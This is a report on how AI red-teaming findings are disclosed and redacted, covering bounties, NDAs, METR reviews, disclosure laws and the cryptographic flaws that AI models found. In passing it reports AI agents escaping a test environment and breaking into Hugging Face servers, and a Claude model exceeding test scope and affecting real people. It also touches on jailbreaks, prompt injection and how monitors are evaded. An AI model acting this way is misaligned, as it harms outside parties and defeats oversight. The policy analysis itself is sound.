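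All six exercises found risky behaviour, but none led a developer to decide against releasing the model. The developers may have fixed the faults instead, but they often gave no details of their mitigations for publicly available models, and there was no standard for reporting improvements. Feffer and colleagues therefore often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a risk adequately. They also suggest that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outside teams that might recommend it usually lack the power to block one.

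The exercises also differed in how much time testers had. Two developers tested for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. Testers with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce, so a report may lack findings about a harder attack only because testers had too little time to try it. None of the public accounts of the six exercises gave the full cost, although publishing it would have given attackers little help.

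Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for future exercises, including who will carry out each mitigation, how anyone will check that it works, and who is accountable. Their sample came from public reports and news stories, so it may understate what developers did privately. The sample is also old, and OpenAI's recent accounts of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe retests in much more detail than the six cases did.

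### One score can hide different risks

A developer can test a model before adding safeguards, to learn what it could do for an attacker, or afterwards, to learn what users can get from it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 study published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should report both results. The table shows the study's findings from comparing developers' published tests.

| Developer and model | What the developer had published |
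|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results before and after mitigation |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Results before mitigation, from "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results after mitigation only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A statement that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious people |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results after mitigation |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety evaluation |

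One result is not enough. Suppose a tester sends the same dangerous requests to three systems and counts the accurate, dangerous answers that reach the user.

| System | Requests the model answers | Answers that are accurate | Accurate answers the filter blocks | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe model, strong filter | 50% | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| Safe model, no filter | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
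| Ignorant model, no filter | 50% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

All three systems would have a final result of 1%. But an attacker who got past the first system's filter would receive dangerous answers to half of all requests. The second system has no filter, although a jailbreak might overcome the model's training to refuse. The third is safe only while it lacks knowledge, and if a more knowledgeable successor answered the same requests accurately, the result would rise to 50%.

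Filters can also fail without an attack. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the document of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". In the invented example, if 5% of requests to the first system bypassed the filter, the overall rate would rise from 1% to about 3.5%. A tester whose requests all went through the filter would still measure 1%.

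*Mind the Mitigation Gap* also tried the approach on four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
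|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Measuring only compliance or only knowledge would miss important differences between the models. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance rates, but o1 scored far higher on chemistry knowledge and its safety depended more on its safeguards. GPT-4o's knowledge score was similar to o1's, but it complied much more often. The case study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a ranking, because the models are now obsolete, answering chemistry questions is a weak test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the study itself calls its thresholds for high risk (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) arbitrary.

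Some reports from 2026 come closer to what the study recommends. OpenAI published results with and without blocking for one GPT-5.6 jailbreak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses its models' covert capabilities separately from whether mitigations would prevent harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testing before mitigation is now standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Results after mitigation remain less complete. For example, Anthropic published a block rate for the original attack using the Fable 5 technique that Amazon reported, but not for variants. These examples come from only two developers, so they don't show whether the others in the 2025 comparison have improved.

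Testing without safeguards can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. This is a reason to contain such tests better, but not to withhold the scores, which reveal much less about how to carry out an attack than the prompts do.

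### Private and public versions of a risk report

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

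Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples withheld from the public version.

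Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because monitoring is good, it may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but if the models just can't do much harm yet, as with the ignorant model in the invented example, the next model needs a new assessment.

Redaction can make a system look safer even when the company doesn't mean to mislead. An example of a monitoring failure may show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to avoid detection. A company that removes such examples for security reasons leaves readers with a more favourable sample. Readers should therefore treat withheld evidence as unknown rather than assume it would support the published conclusion. An outside reviewer can help by stating whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, as METR did here, which reveals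 almost no operational detail.

Anthropic's public report does include some unflattering material, such as an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the company's candour, presuming that it had not silently left out anything worse. Readers of the public version cannot check whether it did.

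Redaction also affected METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competing developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

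The risk report's public wording also conveyed less uncertainty than the private version. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under a factor of two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

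METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is useful and takes little effort, but readers still have to trust METR. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements nobody else can examine. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's evidence against an accepted test.

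Some people doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those companies' staff.

These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, finds that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But where a company holds a veto, the public may never see the harshest reviews, so readers can't tell from the published ones how freely METR can criticise.

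Outside review can also help a company find problems it has missed. After several Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic reports that, while assembling material for METR, it found transcripts the search had missed, and these led to a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

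### Three sets of interviews

Published reports rarely describe what happened inside an organisation after it received a finding. Three interview studies give a partial view. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines how people organise tests of generative AI. *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers interviews with security professionals about programmes for receiving outside reports of flaws. *Behind the Curtain* (Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) covers interviews with hosting providers, the companies that run websites for customers.

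| Study | Interviews | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 26, plus observation at three public red-teaming events | Public events may differ from private tests |
| Rivera Pérez and colleagues | 18, at 15 organisations | Only three organisations had no disclosure programme, and ten were in the Netherlands |
| Stivala and colleagues | 24, at hosting providers and web agencies in 11 countries | Only three companies had more than 1,000 employees |

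Interviews can reveal reasons that a scan of vulnerable websites can't, but they don't measure how common each reason is. The people who agreed to take part may work for better-run organisations than those who declined, and they had some reason to make their employers look good. Only the study by Singh and colleagues is about AI.

### Why clear reports go unfixed

Most of the hosting providers said they routinely handled vulnerability notices. They removed phishing pages and malware, but considered flaws in a customer's website the responsibility of the customer or their web agency. A provider could therefore act on a notice promptly and still leave the weakness in place.

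Low fees and a high number of hacked sites discouraged providers from doing more. In an invented example, if a customer pays $60 a year and a repair takes a technician two hours at $40 an hour, the repair costs more than the year's fee. Providers blamed negligent website owners, while earlier studies of owners found that many undervalued their sites or lacked the skill to secure them. A clearer description of the attack would not change who pays for repairs.

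Some of the weak results in the notification trials may have come from providers that read the notice and decided that the flaw was the customer's problem. From outside, such a provider looks much like one that never received the notice. Stock and colleagues found that intermediaries often failed to pass warnings on. Stivala and colleagues found that most providers were reachable through established channels, and that individual employees often decided how to respond. But interviews in the German trial showed that delivery sometimes failed too, at least for website owners.

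AI products have a similar division of responsibility. A company that builds an email assistant on another developer's model usually can't retrain the model, while the model's developer can't change what the assistant may read. Each could reasonably expect the other to handle a prompt injection. Some AI flaws may also fall outside the rules of the programme that receives the report. Rivera Pérez and colleagues cite a large study in which AI vendors often treated jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model states as fact) as out of scope, but accepted conventional security flaws more consistently. A complete finding about a jailbreak could therefore reach someone who has no duty to act on it.

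Before starting a disclosure programme, many organisations worried that they would receive too many poor reports and have too few staff to handle them. Rivera Pérez and colleagues found that these problems did occur but were usually manageable. However, their interviews ended in January 2026, about six months before the CVE forum at which some participants described a surge in reports. This finding may no longer hold for organisations that receive many AI-generated reports.

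Having a programme doesn't guarantee a repair either. Rivera Pérez and colleagues discuss earlier research in which organisations with a formal policy responded to more reports and resolved more flaws than others, but about half of the reported flaws still had no answer or no fix after 90 days. Earlier studies also found that security teams struggled to coordinate with product teams and to get repairs prioritised. This fits the result at the University of California San Diego, where patching rose sharply after the IT team gave administrators repair instructions and a list of affected machines. A busy engineer may benefit more from such help than from a longer account of the attack.

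The threat of publicity may push a company to make a repair, as Schneier argued, but it also gives staff a reason to play down a finding. Organisations with disclosure programmes had to deal with internal defensiveness about publishing their flaws. In the interviews, whether an organisation had a programme depended on a combination of staff, support from its leaders and awareness of regulation, and no single barrier explained why some had none. The importance of regulation is consistent with the German privacy trial, in which mentioning fines increased the rate of repairs.

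The interviews about AI red-teaming suggest that some testing happens too late. Singh and colleagues describe a typical exercise in which organisers give critical thinkers access to a system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and analyse the results to reduce that behaviour. At public events, participants can evaluate only systems that developers have already built. If they find a problem that calls for a different design, fixing it is expensive, and the developer may prefer to add a filter.

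Singh and colleagues also criticise the focus on prompts. Red teams in other fields often find gaps in an organisation that cause its systems to fail. For example, if a company releases updates without repeating old safety tests, a tester who records only the prompt and the bad answer will miss the cause. The company may fix that answer and then reintroduce the fault in the next update. To address this, NIST's guide to conventional testing calls for a recommendation that deals with the root cause.

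A finding could also name the person or team able to make each repair, and who should act if they refuse. European rules for financial firms require the remediation plan to identify the responsible staff. The interviews give good reason to do the same in AI reports, especially when one company supplies the model and another builds the product. But none of the three studies compared reports with and without a named owner, so we don't know how much this would increase repairs.

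## Who may see the attack details: contracts, policies and laws

Naming the engineer who can repair a flaw helps only if the tester is allowed to tell that engineer about it. For most outside testers, a contract or published policy determines this, and often also whether they may tell a government, another developer with the same flaw, or the public. The terms vary even within one company. Anthropic forbids participants in its biological bounty from publishing a jailbreak even after it is fixed, but people who report cyber jailbreaks may publish once they have agreed on the timing.

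### Bounties for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. Both require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that made the model answer all five of the programme's biology questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Participants signed an NDA covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still sign an NDA.

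Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with the current classifiers. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose almost anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed, the test questions and any details of the classifiers. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever they submit.

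Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether these agreements let a participant warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's wording seems to require consent for that too. A participant who finds a jailbreak that works on five developers' models might therefore tell only one of them.

### Anthropic's cyber programme and Google's exclusion

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms as unusually open. Anthropic does not pay for submissions, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers.

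Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google told researchers that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" and asked them to use the feedback functions in its products instead. The bounty does cover attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval, so Google seems to sort reports by the harm the attack causes. The email assistant's flaw might qualify if the tester could show stolen data, but probably not if the tester showed only that the model had followed a stranger's instructions.

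Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave Google's original reasons in more detail. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. The number of possible jailbreaks may also be unlimited. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons not to provide a proper way to report one.

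Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback functions, which let a user mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful. Neither function has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, and neither guarantees a response. The finding in a universal jailbreak is the method, so an engineer who received only the bad answer would have little to work with.

| Programme | Who can report | What the reporter may tell others | Consent and timing |
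|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty (April 2026 terms) | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Nothing about the prompts, answers or findings | OpenAI's consent, with no stated end date |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | That the programme exists and that they take part | Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | The jailbreak, including to other developers | The reporter agrees the publication date with Anthropic |
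| Google, AI bounty | Anyone, but jailbreaks don't qualify | Details of flaws that do qualify | Reasonable notice, but no consent (2024 statement) |

OpenAI also has a public bounty for other safety problems, which excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Because of this threshold, staff don't have to try to reproduce rare events. Brown and Jaycox describe that problem at Google, where a reviewer can't tell a mistaken report from an attack that works once in a hundred tries. But a scammer who can send hundreds of emails needs a success rate of only about 1%. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been a borderline case.

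### Reasons for keeping findings secret

Anthropic says its NDA is meant to protect the programme's confidentiality, and OpenAI gives no reason in its two announcements. There are other plausible reasons for secrecy. Anyone can paste in a working prompt, and a developer that has blocked one version may still be vulnerable to variants, so a "resolved" jailbreak can remain useful to an attacker. The companies also reuse their test questions, and someone who knew them could prepare a prompt that passed the test without being universal.

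Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but they object to secrecy without an end date, which they think protects the companies' reputations more than the public. They also suspect that developers ignore some reports because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them. That motive is plausible, but the unanswered email to SpaceXAI doesn't establish it, since an overworked or badly organised team might also not have replied.

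One explanation for the difference between Anthropic's two programmes is outside pressure, since the US government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. Another possible explanation is that defenders can use a description of a cyberattack to repair their software, while few people can use instructions for a pathogen to protect anyone. This is a better reason to keep the model's answers secret than to keep the method secret, because a method that defeats the cyber safeguards may also defeat the biological ones.

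Both companies allow themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software. For reports from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a default of 30 days before public disclosure for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the period is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI commits to no fixed dates and normally waits for the vendor's consent, but it may go to the authorities or the public without consent, for example if the vendor doesn't respond. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones,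 which may take longer to fix.

A software maintainer who receives a bug report from Anthropic therefore has weeks before publication, while a person who reports a biological jailbreak to Anthropic may never be allowed to publish. The difference is partly fair, because a patch can remove a software bug completely, but that doesn't explain why the person who found the jailbreak isn't allowed to publish even the class of attack and the date it was fixed.

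Short deadlines can pass before a flaw is fixed, which is when publication helps attackers most. According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were recent, and some maintainers may have made repairs without telling Anthropic. But if repairs continue at about this pace, many of the new deadlines will pass with no fix available.

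Confidentiality terms can also loosen after a programme starts. Partners in Project Glasswing originally had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings, tools and code with regulators, software maintainers and the public at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

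Barton-Cooper and Gleave want four changes that each developer could make now. NDAs would no longer stop researchers from telling governments and other affected developers what they found or, after a fix or an agreed period, from describing the work in general terms. Developers would publish their criteria for grading severity in enough detail for outside specialists to apply them. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Developers would also regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement for this.

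The grading proposal includes an appeal, in which an independent expert could assess a disputed jailbreak against the published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would publish how often this happened. Readers could then see whether a company routinely downgraded findings, without learning anything about the attacks.

In the longer term they want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the finding with help from specialists, and coordinate notices to developers and governments. After the embargo, it would pay the researcher a bounty, help them publish, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. FLARE-AI, which can already send reports into CERT's coordination process, is a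 first step.

Some of their complaints were out of date or overstated by the time they published in August. OpenAI had made its biological bounty permanent a month earlier. They also wrote that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for this, and in May 2026 Anthropic's general bounty policy gave an email address for other jailbreaks. The form doesn't guarantee a reply, but their criticism still fits Google and SpaceXAI better than it fits Anthropic.

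Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also benefit from their own proposals, which would give testers more pay, more credit and more freedom to publish. They more or less acknowledge this by describing their work. Gleave sits on METR's board and runs FAR.AI, which tests models for governments and for developers including OpenAI. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Their interest is a reason to check their account against the companies' own terms, which mostly confirm what they say about the NDAs.

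A clearinghouse would depend financially on the companies it grades, because the participating developers would pay the bounties. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models before anyone had fixed them, which FLARE-AI is designed to avoid. An organisation that only passed on encrypted reports would be a less attractive target, but it couldn't grade the reports.

### One finding, three versions

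A tester can write one finding in three versions: full evidence for the developer, limited evidence for governments and other affected developers, and a summary for the public. The table applies this division to the fields of a complete finding. No current standard prescribes exactly this one.

| Field | Developer of the system | Governments and other affected developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
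| Assumed attacker | Full account | Full account | Level of access and skill |
| System | Exact version, settings and channel | Affected models and versions | Product and dates |
| Weakness | Cause, as far as anyone knows it | Class and probable cause | Class |
| Exploitation path | Every step, with prompts, code and logs | The method, with working examples for those who must test them | The kind of attack, without steps |
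| Harmful output | Complete, for a few cleared staff | Redacted, with a specialist's grade | The grade only |
| Success rate | Results of every attempt | Rate, number of attempts and method of judging | Rate and number of attempts |
| Severity | Scores with the evidence for each | Scores with reasons | Level and published criteria |
| Mitigation | The exact change | The design, and training examples where useful | Type of change and date |
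| Retest and residual risk | Every variant and result | Results by type of variant | Final rate, attempts and extra false refusals |

The middle version has to serve people with different jobs. A second developer needs the working prompt to test whether its own model is vulnerable, but not the dangerous answer the first model gave. An official deciding whether to restrict a model may need neither if a government tester such as CAISI has reproduced the attack.

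Each version also allows different checks. The first developer can rerun the whole attack. A second developer can confirm that the method works on its own system, but has to rely on the first developer's account of the repair. A government tester with access to the repaired system can also check the repair. An official who receives only redacted outputs can check whether the evidence fits the stated severity, but can't be sure that the tester chose typical examples.

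Members of the public can't reproduce the results, but they can check some of the reasoning. Suppose a summary states that testers needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, that the developer deployed a fix nine days after the report, and that four of 600 new variants then succeeded. Readers can calculate that about 0.7% of the variants still worked, confirm that the developer deployed the fix within a 30-day embargo, and compare the 40 hours with the figure for the next model. If the summary said only that the developer had "addressed" the problem, readers could do none of this, and omitting the figures would barely hinder an attacker.

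A developer or tester can also make a secret report checkable later by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the document, on the day they finish it. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but if they release the report after the embargo, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the report existed by a certain date, but not that its contents are true.

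### What three sets of rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, covers the same kind of model and has applied since January 2026. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital components, and its requirement to report flaws took effect on 11 September 2026.

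| Rules | What the company must report | Recipient and deadline | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk assessments and safeguards for each model, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, by the model's release, and within 2 to 15 days of learning of an incident | From public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
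| SB 53 | A transparency report for each new model, and critical safety incidents | The public, at release, and California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering an incident | From published documents, what it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, with a first warning within 24 hours | Publication of a fixed flaw can wait until users have had a chance to install the patch |

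None of these rules clearly obliges a company to tell the authorities promptly about a jailbreak that a tester has found and nobody has abused. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A tester who obtains weapon instructions from a chatbot and reports them has not caused one. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used the flaw. If the email assistant were part of an app that the Act covers, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to send a warning once a scammer was stealing data through it, but would have no such duty if a red team found the flaw first. The Act also leaves out many services that exist only online, and it is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under it.

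The EU code comes closest to covering test findings. In their reports to the AI Office, developers describe how they evaluated the model and include sample inputs and outputs. These reports are unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Developers also pass on outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. An NDA might therefore keep a tester's report from the regulator, who would have to rely on the developer's description of it.

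Under the Cyber Resilience Act, companies already write something like a layered report. The manufacturer follows its first warning with a notification within 72 hours, which gives the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, any mitigation so far, what users can do and how sensitive the information is. A final report, due within 14 days of a fix being available, adds the severity and the details of the repair. Officials can use these reports to warn people without having a working exploit. The national team can delay passing a notification to its counterparts in other countries on security grounds.

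SB 53 has the most useful rule on redaction. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the removal allows, and keep the original for five years. Readers of a redacted risk report at least know what kind of evidence is missing, and an investigator can later compare the two versions. The law doesn't require the company to state whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, which METR did state in its review of Anthropic's report.

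### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Confidentiality rules also bind a company's own staff, including those who talk to outside evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled anything.

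ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust. It gave no more detail about the reasons, but denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI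 fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither the policies nor the shared material is public. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since an employee can have the job of informing an evaluator and still send something the rules reserve for others, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Balesni's careful removal of details is no defence if OpenAI thought someone else should have decided what was sensitive. Deciding beforehand which fields of a finding an evaluator may receive, and who approves exceptions, would make such a dispute easier to settle.

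SB 53 protects employees who handle the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. The law might therefore protect a researcher who took evidence of such a danger to the attorney general, but it offers no clear protection for giving the same evidence to an evaluator the company had invited to investigate.

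### Flaws in the cryptography that protects the internet

Two months later OpenAI and Anthropic faced a harder version of the question, because they had found weaknesses in other people's systems almost everywhere. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no vendor can remove them with an ordinary patch. They don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers.

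The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are publishing neither their methods nor exact discovery dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The public learned that a weakness exists, that it poses no immediate threat, and that the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards sooner. This is close to what Culp recommended in 2001, with the major exception that the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

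That omission makes defenders' work harder. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that Bitcoin's signatures rest on elliptic-curve mathematics, and that the statement leaves open whether that mathematics is affected. An organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first. Naming the algorithm would help it, but would also show attackers with capable models of their own where to look, and knowing that an attack exists may already make it much easier to find.

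On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a joint notice issued the same day by the agency and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, or confined to certain systems. Nobody outside the small group with access can check whether either explanation is right. Without discovery dates, outsiders also can't check whether the companies reported the flaws "promptly".

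The companies' actions on their own systems are the best public evidence of how seriously they take the findings. They have brought their move to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Hurrying is expensive, and a company that thought the weaknesses trivial would have little reason to do it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse.

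The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, had argued a day earlier that such discoveries call for careful disclosure and continued research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography becomes stronger when people try to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary might find anyway. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, but most cryptographers would recognise the argument, since they trust standards that have survived attacks.

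The companies cite Goldwasser in support of their research, and her argument does support it, but it gives less support to their secrecy. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding the method only gives organisations more time, which helps only if they use it to replace their cryptography. Many will need years. The companies have set no public date for releasing more, and they will probably have to name the affected algorithms well before the slowest organisations have finished, so that those organisations can at least protect the right systems first.
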